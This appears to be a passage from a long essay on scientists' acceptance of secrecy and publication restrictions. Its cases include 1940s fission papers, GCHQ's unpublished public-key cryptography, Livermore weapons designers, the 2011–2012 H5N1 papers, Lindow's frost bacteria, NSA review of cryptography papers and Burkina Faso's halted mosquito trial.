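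The bolder claim, that finished work always gets used eventually, is hard to test. Suppose there is a fixed chance *p* each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war. The chance of going *n* years without use is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 5%, the chance of the 81 years without use since 1945 would be about 1.6%, so the yearly risk has probably been below 5%. If *p* were 1%, the chance would be about 44%, so the record so far would be unsurprising, yet use would still become almost certain over several centuries. The history since Nagasaki therefore cannot refute the claim, though it does show that the wait can be long. At 1% a year, the chance of use would take about 69 years to reach one half, and most of the people who built the first bombs did not live that long after 1945.

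## Whether scientists can be rewarded for work nobody sees or uses

A scientist whose finished work is withheld may never learn whether anyone will use it, and in the meantime she has to apply for jobs. If credit comes only from publishing a result or seeing people use it, she has little reason to accept this arrangement. Scott Stern estimates that biologists give up about a quarter of their pay for the freedom to publish, which suggests that losing that freedom is a large loss. Yet some institutions have kept gifted scientists for decades on work that hardly anyone could read about, so they must have offered other rewards.

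People who think credit depends on publication or use can reply that these institutions hired scientists who never cared much about public credit. Alternatively, an institution may be able to give ambitious scientists a real substitute for public credit.

### The papers that journals dated and held back

Leo Szilard worked out much of a scheme for nuclear secrecy in 1935, more than three years before the discovery of fission. He suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based partly on the physicists' own papers, reports that senior British physicists were unenthusiastic about the idea. They also suspected Szilard of wanting money, because he had taken out a patent.

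Szilard's 1939 plan already protected scientists' credit by having journals date the papers they held back. At the end of March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist working with Szilard, cabled the plan to a member of Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Cooperating laboratories in four countries would get copies of the papers, so the authors would still have some readers. The physicists at Columbia University had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers, and a group in Washington promised to withhold future papers.

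Joliot replied that his opinion was "to publish now". On 22 April his group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it within weeks.

Credit was only one of the French group's reasons for publishing. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They expected private copies to leak to Germany anyway. They had probably also read an American news release that wrongly said the Washington group had made their first discovery before them. They also needed money to develop nuclear power, and might not get it if others published first. A date in an editor's files would have done little to help them get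 that money, because the people deciding on that year's grants would not have seen it.

Szilard seems to have learned from younger physicists' objections. When he asked the government's new uranium committee to organise secrecy, he wrote that not publishing was "a sacrifice" for a physicist who was not yet established. He proposed a special fund to supplement these physicists' salaries. The committee did almost nothing, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

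Szilard had already begun delaying publication. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper on chain reactions in uranium and carbon and asked the journal not to print it yet. The editor acknowledged the paper on a printed card (Tate, 1940). That spring Szilard persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for fission, later called plutonium.

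Enrico Fermi was harder to persuade. He and Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could slow them down in a reactor without stopping the chain reaction. When Szilard asked him to keep this secret, Fermi lost his temper and gave way only after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him too. German physicists later got the measurement wrong and gave up on carbon. Fermi had complied without agreeing, but *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes a 1955 remark in which he credited physicists, and Szilard above all, with starting nuclear secrecy.

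Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these personal favours into a system. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history published in August 1945, he proposed a censorship committee to the National Research Council, an American scientific body, in April 1940. Weart dates the proposal to around the beginning of June. The committee covered every field of possible military interest, and Breit ran its subcommittee on uranium.

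Authors still sent their papers to journals. If an editor was unsure whether to print a paper, he sent a copy to Breit, who usually circulated it to the subcommittee and then told the editor its members' opinions. The journals printed harmless papers and held the sensitive ones, which a limited number of researchers could read. Breit told editors that he expected the held papers to come out eventually, perhaps as a book, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. An author whose paper was held therefore had proof of priority and a few expert readers immediately, and could expect public thanks later.

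### Why the second attempt worked

Dated priority cannot explain why Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed, because the proposal that Joliot rejected had also offered to record dates. The war is a better explanation. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley radiation laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". At the time, German troops were pursuing what remained of the French army. British, French and German physicists had stopped publishing on fission when the war began, and Joliot's main collaborators soon escaped to England. An American who withheld a result in June 1940 therefore had much less reason to fear that someone in Paris would publish it first.

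Breit was also a more persuasive messenger. He had just joined the National Academy of Sciences, and he wrote to editors as the chairman of a committee. In an interview with Weart (1975), *Gregory Breit*, he remembered some scepticism at first. Szilard had supplied most of the idea, but Breit said in the same interview that he had left Szilard off his list of advisers because some people were prejudiced against him.

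Most of the physicists soon had other work as well. According to the Smyth Report, war research occupied so many of them that the committee almost stopped receiving papers. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little new research to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. A physicist with an unpublished paper had lost less if he was now on a well-funded project, with excellent colleagues and a problem he liked, than if he had no such work. Breit thought that many of the bomb's scientists had joined for professional reasons, to continue their research and advance their postwar careers. He recalled how hard the young men at the Chicago laboratory tried to impress visitors when presenting their results.

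The dates probably made agreement easier for people who had other reasons to agree. They were almost no burden to the journals, and an author who wanted to be patriotic did not have to give up his claim. But these physicists had agreed only to delay publication. Many hoped that their own government would use the work, so their cooperation is poor evidence that scientists will accept credit in place of use.

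### The plutonium papers

The best-known authors who waited to publish were the discoverers of plutonium. On 28 January 1941, Glenn Seaborg and three colleagues at Berkeley wrote to the *Physical Review* that they might have made element 94, and in March three of them sent much stronger evidence. In *The Plutonium Story*, Seaborg (1981) stresses that they imposed the secrecy on themselves before the government was paying for the work. They code-named the new element "copper".

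APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces letters about publishing the withheld papers. On 5 March 1946 John Tate, still the journal's editor, sent Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, a list of 18 that he meant to print. Tate later added that he had consulted all the authors and they were in favour. Condon agreed that more delay would only harm research, but he was nervous about the "spy scare hysteria" and wanted more checks. Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the bomb project's declassification committee, replied that such a paper was "the property of the author". He thought neither author nor editor had any legal duty to ask permission, though a prudent editor would. Many of the papers, including those on plutonium, came out in the April issue. A footnote to Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues' first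 letter, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (1946), gives the date of receipt and explains that the authors had withheld it voluntarily.

Five years later Seaborg and Edwin McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. McMillan had openly published the discovery of neptunium, the element before plutonium, in June 1940, to the dismay of physicists as far away as Britain. Seaborg had waited to publish, which evidently did not keep him from winning the prize. *Out in the open* (Ball, 2004) presents the discovery of plutonium as an obvious next step after neptunium. If so, someone else could easily have taken it, and it was useful to have dates showing who was first.

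But these authors were unusually lucky, because plutonium was well known by 1946, after a plutonium bomb had destroyed Nagasaki. A date can establish who was first without making other people interested in the work. Turner recognized what the element could do before anyone had made it, yet he is far less famous.

They also waited only five years, because the war ended. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), the historian said that the people who set up the early secrecy thought it would be temporary, and even military planners expected to lift most of it soon after the war. Instead, control passed from the physicists to civilian officials and then to the army, and many of the bomb's secrets became permanent. Dated priority is worth much less to an author who doesn't know when, or whether, anyone will read the paper.

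### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Three employees of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, waited more than twenty years for public credit for their discovery. It concerned the keys that people use to scramble and unscramble secret messages. In the 1960s the armed forces had to distribute huge quantities of these keys, and everyone assumed that two people could not communicate secretly unless they already shared a secret.

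James Ellis, who had joined GCHQ's cryptographic division in 1965, read a wartime Bell Telephone report about a system in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line. The recipient can then subtract the noise, but an eavesdropper cannot. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls realizing one night in bed that written messages could be protected in a similar way if the recipient took part in the encryption. He proved in January 1970 that this was possible in principle, but he did not know enough number theory to find a practical method.

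Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, about six weeks after joining GCHQ. In his method, the recipient chooses two large prime numbers and tells everyone their product. With the tiny primes 3 and 5, the product is 15. To send the number 7, someone raises it to the 15th power, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, which is 13. The recipient knows the two primes and can use them to work backwards:

- the cube of 13, divided by 5, leaves a remainder of 2;
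- 13 itself, divided by 3, leaves a remainder of 1;
- the only number below 15 that leaves those two remainders is 7.

An eavesdropper would first have to split the product into its primes, which is easy for 15 but extremely hard if the primes are hundreds of digits long. Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, wrote up a different method in January 1974. He later found a simpler one, which let two people agree on a secret key in public.

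The methods were finished in the sense that someone could have built a machine from the reports. GCHQ looked into it and decided that the computers of the day made it too expensive. So these men's work was neither published nor used, although the agency left it unused because of its cost, not because it was dangerous.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published Williamson's second method, which they had found independently, and a team at MIT soon published a method closely related to Cocks's. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* says the Americans became "cryptographic superstars". GCHQ was about to reveal its own part in 1987, but a retired intelligence officer's memoir, *Spycatcher*, embarrassed the government and made the agency cautious again. GCHQ named the three in December 1997, a month after Ellis died at 73.

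Ellis had written his history in 1987, for colleagues. He explained that most scientists want to publish first because their work gets its value from being known, but cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know little about it. Cryptographers therefore work in closed communities large enough to maintain the quality of their work. Ellis seems to have taken this view to heart, since he described putting his proof in a secret report in 1970 as having "published" it.

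He also cared about credit. Colleagues often credited him with Williamson's second method because he had described it to them, but he insisted in the history that "the credit belongs to Malcolm Williamson". People inside GCHQ evidently kept track of who had done what, much as academics do, though for a much smaller audience.

Cocks learned about the MIT team's work from *Scientific American* one lunchtime. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he describes GCHQ as more collaborative than a university because people there want solutions and "you don't really care if they're yours, or a colleague's". He found it awkward when academics asked him about the rumours, but he was unsure how going public would turn out, since there was "some reassurance about being in the shadows". Williamson, by contrast, wanted GCHQ to go public in 1976 to block the Americans' patent, but his managers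 overruled him, according to *The Code Book*, Singh's 1999 history of cryptography.

Ellis and Cocks seem to have accepted the secrecy, and Williamson at least complied with it. But people who join an intelligence agency know they will not publish much. GCHQ could also recruit people like the PhD candidates in Sauermann and Roach's survey who would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Cocks had left a doctorate at Oxford because he did not want to spend three years getting to the useful part. He also gave his interview after a career in which he rose to chief mathematician.

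He could not have known in 1973 how much he was giving up. Hardly anyone outside government used cryptography then, and he says he did not foresee where technology would go. The loss grew over the next twenty years as the internet came to depend on methods like his. A scientist may readily agree to shelve what looks like a clever trick and learn decades later that it was his most important work.

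Ellis's colleagues could not have told him the full value of his work, and praise from insiders means less when they have too narrow an idea of what the work is for. Some of them had thought his idea crazy, and the agency as a whole treated the solution as interesting but unaffordable. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the American cryptographer Schneier points out that the British never thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and which businesses need far more than armies do. He also says that they did not see the invention as a way to manage keys, but Ellis says he started from that problem.

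GCHQ's claim to have been first also rests mainly on its own documents. Diffie has accepted that the British made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, but Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, questioned the agency's account. Seaborg's claim did not depend on his laboratory's own records, because a journal editor outside the laboratory had kept his letters.

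### Weapons designers at Livermore

For the people who designed American nuclear weapons after 1945, success meant that nobody ever fired their weapons in war. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson wanted to know how they came to find this satisfying. He had campaigned against nuclear weapons before he began the research for *Nuclear Rites* (1996), his study of the Livermore laboratory in California. Without a security clearance, he could not watch anyone design a bomb, so in the late 1980s he lived in the town, went to its churches and clubs, and interviewed both weapons scientists and protesters. He heard what the scientists were willing to tell an outsider, which may be tidier than what they told one another.

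The scientists' politics varied more than Gusterson had expected, and some had opposed the Vietnam War. But they agreed on what he calls the laboratory's "central axiom", that it built nuclear weapons so that nobody would use them. New recruits seem to have learned this more from colleagues and the work itself than from formal teaching. Someone could dislike a particular missile or president and still believe that a reliable stockpile kept the peace. Scientists mostly treated remaining moral doubts as a private matter, to discuss at home or in church if at all.

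Nuclear weapons designers built their careers on tests. They competed for the few underground tests held in Nevada each year, and had to defend their ideas before senior colleagues who looked for mistakes. A team might then work on an approved design for a year or more before the explosion, which showed within a fraction of a second how well the designer had predicted its power. Gusterson compares the process to an initiation rite. A first test turned a newcomer into a real weapons designer, and further tests raised that person's standing. In a later essay on authorship, he writes that these reputations spread mostly by word of mouth, because the important reports were secret and the public credited weapons to laboratories, if to anyone.

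The designers' situation therefore resembled that of Ellis and Cocks less than it first appears. The military kept the finished weapons ready to fire, as the designers had intended, and the designers had seen the devices explode in the desert. Deterrence is a use, because it works only if the enemy knows about the weapons and believes they function. The designers accepted only that no one would fire their weapons in a war. Samuel Cohen's neutron bomb lost even its deterrent role when the government scrapped it.

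Scientists in other fields may find it hard to get this kind of satisfaction. A designer at Livermore could look at decades without a nuclear war and believe that he had helped prevent one, even though he could not prove it. A toxin's gene sequence that is kept secret, or an AI model that a company withholds from its customers, doesn't deter an enemy. The people who made it can say only that they avoided a harm that might never have happened.

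The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, and Congress and three successive presidents then turned a temporary halt into a lasting one. The weapons stayed in service for the same purpose. If that purpose had been enough to satisfy the designers, the end of testing should not have troubled them much.

The end of nuclear testing troubled weapons scientists, and the government spent heavily to give them other work. Its stockpile stewardship programme cost roughly $4.5 billion a year and paid scientists to check ageing weapons with supercomputers and with experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. It also paid for the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, a giant laser for studying fusion. Younger scientists learned by recalculating old tests, and Gusterson's later work describes veterans who worried that nobody would ever again have to prove their judgment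 with a test in the desert. The Cold War had just ended, so some of the gloom was probably about budgets and the loss of an enemy. Still, the laboratories survived, and the laser gave some of their scientists results they could publish. In December 2022 it produced more energy from fusion than its beams had delivered to the fuel, and newspapers around the world reported it.

New work may have been the most useful of these substitutes, because it does not depend on anyone opening a file. It also helped the fission physicists in 1940 and Bill Patrick at Fort Detrick. But an employer has to keep paying for it, and the new project has to interest people who were proud of the old one.

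### What insiders can take away

A scientist known only inside a secret laboratory depends on the people who run it. Roy Woodruff led Livermore's weapons design work in the 1980s. He came to believe that Edward Teller was being much too optimistic with the Reagan administration about Project Excalibur, the nuclear-powered laser for missile defence. He wrote letters to correct Teller's account, but the laboratory's director would not let him send them. Woodruff resigned his post in 1985 and ended up in a small, windowless office. The public heard about the dispute only two years later, when his complaint leaked.

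During those two years, Livermore's scientists would have seemed contented to anyone who judged by their public statements. Fermi's anger over the carbon measurement and Williamson's wish to go public in 1976 also came out only in later recollections. A laboratory that controls both what its scientists may publish and what their colleagues think of them can make compliance look much like acceptance.

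Secrecy can also make leaving a job difficult. A biologist who publishes can take her reputation to another employer, but Cocks could not have mentioned his best result in a job application until he had been at GCHQ for 24 years.

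## Whether scientists keep to a ruling they did not make

Most scientists, unlike GCHQ's cryptographers, never agree in advance to let someone else decide what they may publish, and some first hear from an outside authority after finishing their work. They may accept its ruling as final, or they may come to oppose it, obeying for now while they wait for it to fail.

The ban on the Fort Detrick scientists' weapons never ended, so they never had to show whether they accepted it. The restrictions on bird flu researchers, a plant pathologist in California and American cryptographers later ended or weakened, so these scientists did have to show whether they accepted them. Mosquito researchers in Burkina Faso received their order to stop only in 2025.

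### Two papers on bird flu

In autumn 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper on H5N1 to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Each team had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

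The American government consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. In December the board recommended publishing the main findings without the details that would let others make such a virus. The advice was not binding, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that NIH, which had funded both studies, agreed with it and that the journals held the papers back. Erasmus said its researchers had reservations but would observe the advice. The authors had little choice, since their funder and both journals supported the board.

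In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments discuss it. The pause lasted a year. When the researchers ended it, they asked colleagues who worked in the United States or had American funding to keep waiting until the American government had decided its rules. They could have told everyone to resume, so the request is some evidence that they accepted the government's right to decide. But anyone who ignored the request would also have risked losing a grant.

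Meanwhile the authors had presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting and revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned both authors and heard a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

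The board's test was whether someone could directly misuse the information to cause a serious danger soon, or whether the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority thought neither paper met that description, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's virus probably was both, and that surveillance was too slow for anyone to benefit from the details in the near future. One of the six, Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP, complained to NIH that officials had designed the meeting to produce the result it did.

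The health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

The Dutch government also required Fouchier to apply for an export licence, because it held that sending the paper to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology, as Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) recount in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*. He first said that he would publish without a licence. He then applied, though he still did not accept the requirement, and the government granted the licence within days. Erasmus went to court anyway to establish that he had never needed one. It lost in 2013, and an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence. By then the paper had been in print for three years, so Erasmus was contesting who would decide about future papers.

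### Why nobody could share the details with a few

The 2011 redaction plan was for the journals to leave the details out and for someone to then give them privately to the health officials and researchers who needed them, but nobody had a way to share them like this. In March 2012 the board was still writing of a "pressing need" for one, and noted that many of the difficulties were legal.

One difficulty was that the details were most useful in the countries where the virus was circulating among birds, so an American agency would have had to send them abroad and decide which foreign laboratories to refuse. Those countries also supplied the virus samples that flu surveillance depends on. The board worried that they would think the United States was keeping useful health information to itself, and that international cooperation would suffer.

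A secret that many people need is also hard to keep. Suppose 130 laboratories had a good reason to see the details and each had a 1% chance of leaking them. The chance that none would leak is 0.99 to the power of 130, or about 27%. With five laboratories it would be about 95%, but five could not watch for dangerous viruses all over the world.

Some people also knew the results already. Fouchier had described his at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and editors and referees had copies of the papers. The board concluded that someone should identify such problems early in the research rather than when a manuscript was ready for publication.

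### American rules since 2012

The government adopted this advice on 29 March 2012, the day the board met, by issuing its first policy for overseeing such research, which required funders to look for the danger while a project was under way. In October 2014 it stopped paying for experiments that might make influenza or two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. People call this gain-of-function research, though the term also covers much harmless work. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government began to review such projects one by one. In 2019 *Science* reported that the reviewers had cleared both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams to resume.

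The two men waited through their own pause and a much longer government one, then returned to the same line of research. Their return suggests that years of restriction had not changed their minds about whether the work was worth doing, though it was not defiance, since they had never promised to give it up.

The rules have since become less settled. A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump signed an executive order the day before to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The White House missed that deadline, which disappointed people who wanted tighter control. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts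 for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arrived nearly eleven months late. It sorts experiments by seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment. The government will not fund a project that could seriously harm society if it aims at one of these outcomes or runs a substantial risk of producing one. If a project only might produce one, an independent body reviews it first and is supposed to answer within 90 days. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Galen Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules applied to a limited list of microbes, but the new policy covers any microbe if the consequences could be bad enough.

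Before applying for money, scientists must judge for themselves whether their proposed work is forbidden and sign a statement of their answer. If an experiment unexpectedly becomes forbidden work, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Many scientists dislike the policy, including some who wanted stricter rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter oversight, said that it could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to scare people away from infectious disease research altogether. Other specialists warned that it could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak, as Martonicz (2026) reports in *Can We Prepare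 for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*

Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025, about half of them connected with tuberculosis, were still suspended when the policy came out. They stay suspended until the funding agencies have set up the review body and issued detailed guidance, which the policy gives them 180 days to do. A tuberculosis researcher whose project stopped in mid-2025 may therefore wait a year and a half to learn exactly what standard the project has to meet.

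The policy does little about finished papers. Journals "could consider" a stricter review of worrying manuscripts, so editors are in about the same position as in 2011. The policy also does not cover privately funded work at institutions that take no federal money. According to a footnote, stopping such work would require a new law.

### Bacteria against frost

Steven Lindow's dispute was about a bacterium he had altered. Lindow, a plant pathologist at Berkeley, had found that some common bacteria on leaves make a protein that helps ice form, and that plants without these bacteria survive slightly colder nights. He removed the gene for the protein. If a farmer sprayed the altered bacteria on a crop early enough, they would occupy the leaves before the ordinary ones could. In 1982, after they had worked on laboratory plants, Lindow asked NIH to let him try them on potatoes in a field.

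The NIH guidelines that followed Asilomar at first prohibited any deliberate release of gene-spliced organisms, but from 1978 the director could make exceptions. NIH was not paying for Lindow's test, but he had to ask its permission because his university took NIH money for other research, as Pendorf (1985) explains in *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms*. NIH's advisory committee put off his first request over environmental questions, then unanimously supported a revised one, which the director approved in 1983.

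In 1981 the committee had proposed making these guidelines entirely voluntary, and scientists wrote in to object. Some thought the public was not ready, or that towns would pass harsher rules of their own. The scientists who objected seem to have been willing to live under binding rules, at least when other scientists applied them and the objectors feared something worse.

Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner who wanted to stop all genetic engineering, sued NIH in September 1983. In May 1984 a federal judge, John Sirica, halted Lindow's test. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld the halt but lifted a wider ban on NIH approving other releases. Neither court found that the bacteria were dangerous, but the appeals court held that NIH had not examined the possible environmental effects as carefully as the law required. It ruled that the test could not go ahead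 until someone had completed a proper assessment.

Lindow obeyed the order but kept working on the problem. While a court case held up the gene-spliced bacteria, he and Advanced Genetic Sciences, an Oakland company developing a similar product, ran field tests of frost-fighting bacteria made with older methods, which use chemicals or radiation to cause mutations. The journalist Baskin (1987) points out in *Testing The Future* that these methods are cruder and less predictable than gene splicing but were largely unregulated. The scientists were within their rights, though the order had pushed them towards the less precise technique.

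The company, less patient than Lindow, put engineered bacteria into trees on its own roof before it had permission to test them outdoors. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had by then taken charge of such tests, fined it. Another firm, Mycogen, found a legal way around the rules by killing its engineered bacteria before spraying them, so that the dead cells served only as capsules for an insecticide. Its president told Baskin that he was ready to switch to live bacteria as soon as the rules allowed. He closely resembles the opponent who waits for a ruling to fail, but he had a product to sell while he waited.

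Advanced Genetic Sciences finally sprayed its strawberries on 24 April 1987, hours after vandals had pulled up many of the plants, and Lindow planted his potatoes five days later. According to UC ANR, the University of California's agricultural service, the bacteria cut damage from typical frosts by an average of 80% in the two tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* reported that by the next year further trials attracted little attention, even from the groups that had sued.

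Yet nobody ever sold the engineered bacteria. Lindow had spent about $100,000 meeting the EPA's requirements for the tests alone, and no company wanted to pay for further approval and then face a public backlash. "Nobody wants genetically engineered organisms," he said many years later in Inside Climate News' *Ice-fighting Bacteria Could Help California Crops Survive Frost*. He had turned to natural strains that also crowd out the harmful bacteria, and one reached the market, though as a treatment for a disease of apple and pear trees. The court had delayed his field test by about three years, but the lack of a willing seller kept his invention off farms for good. He seems to have accepted this partly because he had another way to work on frost.

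### Cryptographers and the NSA

In 1977 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Mitchel Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that the office did not explain the order, say how long it would last or mention any way to appeal. After public protests, the government withdrew the order in June 1978.

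The order came after university researchers had begun to publish methods that intelligence agencies had hoped to keep secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had few means of stopping them. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published by Technology's Stories, reports that by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the arms export rules to publications was unconstitutional. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, complained publicly that the government had too little power over outside cryptographers.

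An association of universities then set up a nine-member study group, which included Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no access to secrets and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary trial instead:

- Authors would send a paper to the NSA at the same time as they sent it to a journal.
- The NSA would return it promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could.
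- An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Authors and journals could ignore the result.

Davida was the only member to vote against it. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. He was also the only member who had received a secrecy order, which may have biased him or helped him understand the issue better.

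By the time Wallerstein wrote, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and had settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a good part of the field seems to have taken part. Because participation was voluntary, this is better evidence of acceptance than anything in the bird flu case. But the review burdened authors very little. A paper had roughly a 4% chance of meeting an objection, and the review did not delay publication because the journal's referees were reading the paper at the same time.

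The NSA saw that as the scheme's weakness. If someone submitted a radical breakthrough, referees would have copies before the agency could object. The concern was reasonable. The scheme's early record cannot show what would have happened, because no author had yet been asked to give up an important result. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper by one of its cryptographers, Ralph Merkle, at the NSA's request. John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed such secrecy, got a copy and posted it online.

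### An order to stop in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research project with funding from the Gates Foundation, had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012, studying whether altered mosquitoes could reduce the number that spread malaria. For a trial in 2025, its local scientists had males altered to father mostly sons, which is useful because only females bite. These insects did not carry a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all offspring inherit, so the alteration should have faded from the wild population. The insects were ready for the trial, but the scientists regarded them as a step towards a final product.

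The team had more permission than Lindow did. Target Malaria lists approvals in July 2025 from the national biosafety agency, the environmental assessment agency and a health ethics committee, as well as the agreement of the villages concerned. On 11 August it released male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan, 16,000 of them according to ISAAA's *Burkina Faso Suspends Field Trials of GM Mosquito* (2025). A week later the authorities told the team to suspend everything. On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project, even though its own biosafety agency had issued one of the July permits.

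Patinvoh (2025) noted in *Burkina*, a report for the Senegalese site Seneweb, that the ministry's announcement did not give clear reasons. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*, describes a disinformation campaign and a raid on the laboratory, after which the government cited a lack of public support. Local opponents had campaigned against the release, and some presumably had sincere objections. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) points to another likely motive, since the country's military rulers had been putting pressure on foreign-funded organisations generally.

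The scientists complied. The authorities sealed the buildings where the scientists kept the mosquitoes and said they would destroy the remaining samples, which left the scientists no means of defying the ruling. In its statement, the project called the team "ready to cooperate" and did not criticise the government. An outsider can infer almost nothing from this about what the scientists thought, because they still lived and worked in a country where criticising the government could be dangerous.

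### What made a ruling easier to keep

| Case | Legal force | Test the work had to pass | Way to appeal | When the ruling came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers | None for the board's advice; the Dutch licence was a legal requirement | Whether someone could soon misuse the details | No formal route, but the board looked at revised papers | After the work, before publication |
| Lindow's bacteria | Court order | A proper environmental assessment | Yes, and the appeal partly succeeded | After laboratory work, before the field test |
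| Cryptography papers | None | The NSA's view of national security | A five-member committee | After the work, before or during journal review |
| Burkina Faso's mosquitoes | Government order | None announced | None announced | After official approval and the first release |

Legal force made little difference to whether scientists obeyed. Flu researchers and cryptographers followed advice they could lawfully have ignored, while the clearest breach, on the roof in Oakland, was of a binding rule. But the advice came from people with power over them, so following it was not purely voluntary. The flu researchers depended on NIH for money, and the cryptographers had just seen a secrecy order imposed.

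A clear test seems to have mattered more, because it gave the scientists a way to respond other than complaining. Lindow's side knew it needed an environmental assessment. Kawaoka and Fouchier could add data and clarify their papers. The Burkinabè team had already passed every test it knew of, and no experiment it could run would have answered an objection the government had not clearly stated.

An appeal gives an angry scientist a way to contest a ruling, and most of those who objected in these cases used whatever route they had. Erasmus sued, the University of California appealed, and Davida wrote a minority report. It is less clear whether appeals led anyone to accept a ruling. Erasmus kept litigating after it had got everything it needed, which looks more like preparing for the next dispute than accepting the ruling.

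On the whole, outside rulings changed what these scientists did but not what they believed. The flu researchers and Lindow went back to the disputed work when they could, which fits the view that a ruling creates opponents who wait. But they waited openly, and none of the rulings against them was permanent. These disputes are also famous, and a scientist who accepted a refusal and took up another project would not have made the news. The record therefore probably exaggerates how much resentment such rulings cause.

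All four rulings came after scientists had done much of the work, when giving it up is hardest. The American policy of 2026 is meant to avoid this by refusing funding beforehand, but an early ruling depends on guessing what an experiment will produce. In 2012 the board could read two completed papers and question their authors, and it still split 12 to 6 on one of them. Under the new policy, a biologist has to answer much the same question about an experiment nobody has done, and may lose five years of funding for missing a danger that turns up later.

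## Whether restraint lasts when a rival does not hold back

A court order or funding rule binds everyone it covers, so a scientist who obeys one knows that at least some of her competitors must obey it too. A company that voluntarily holds back a finished product has no such assurance. If a rival builds and sells the same thing, the company has lost the income and prevented little of the harm.

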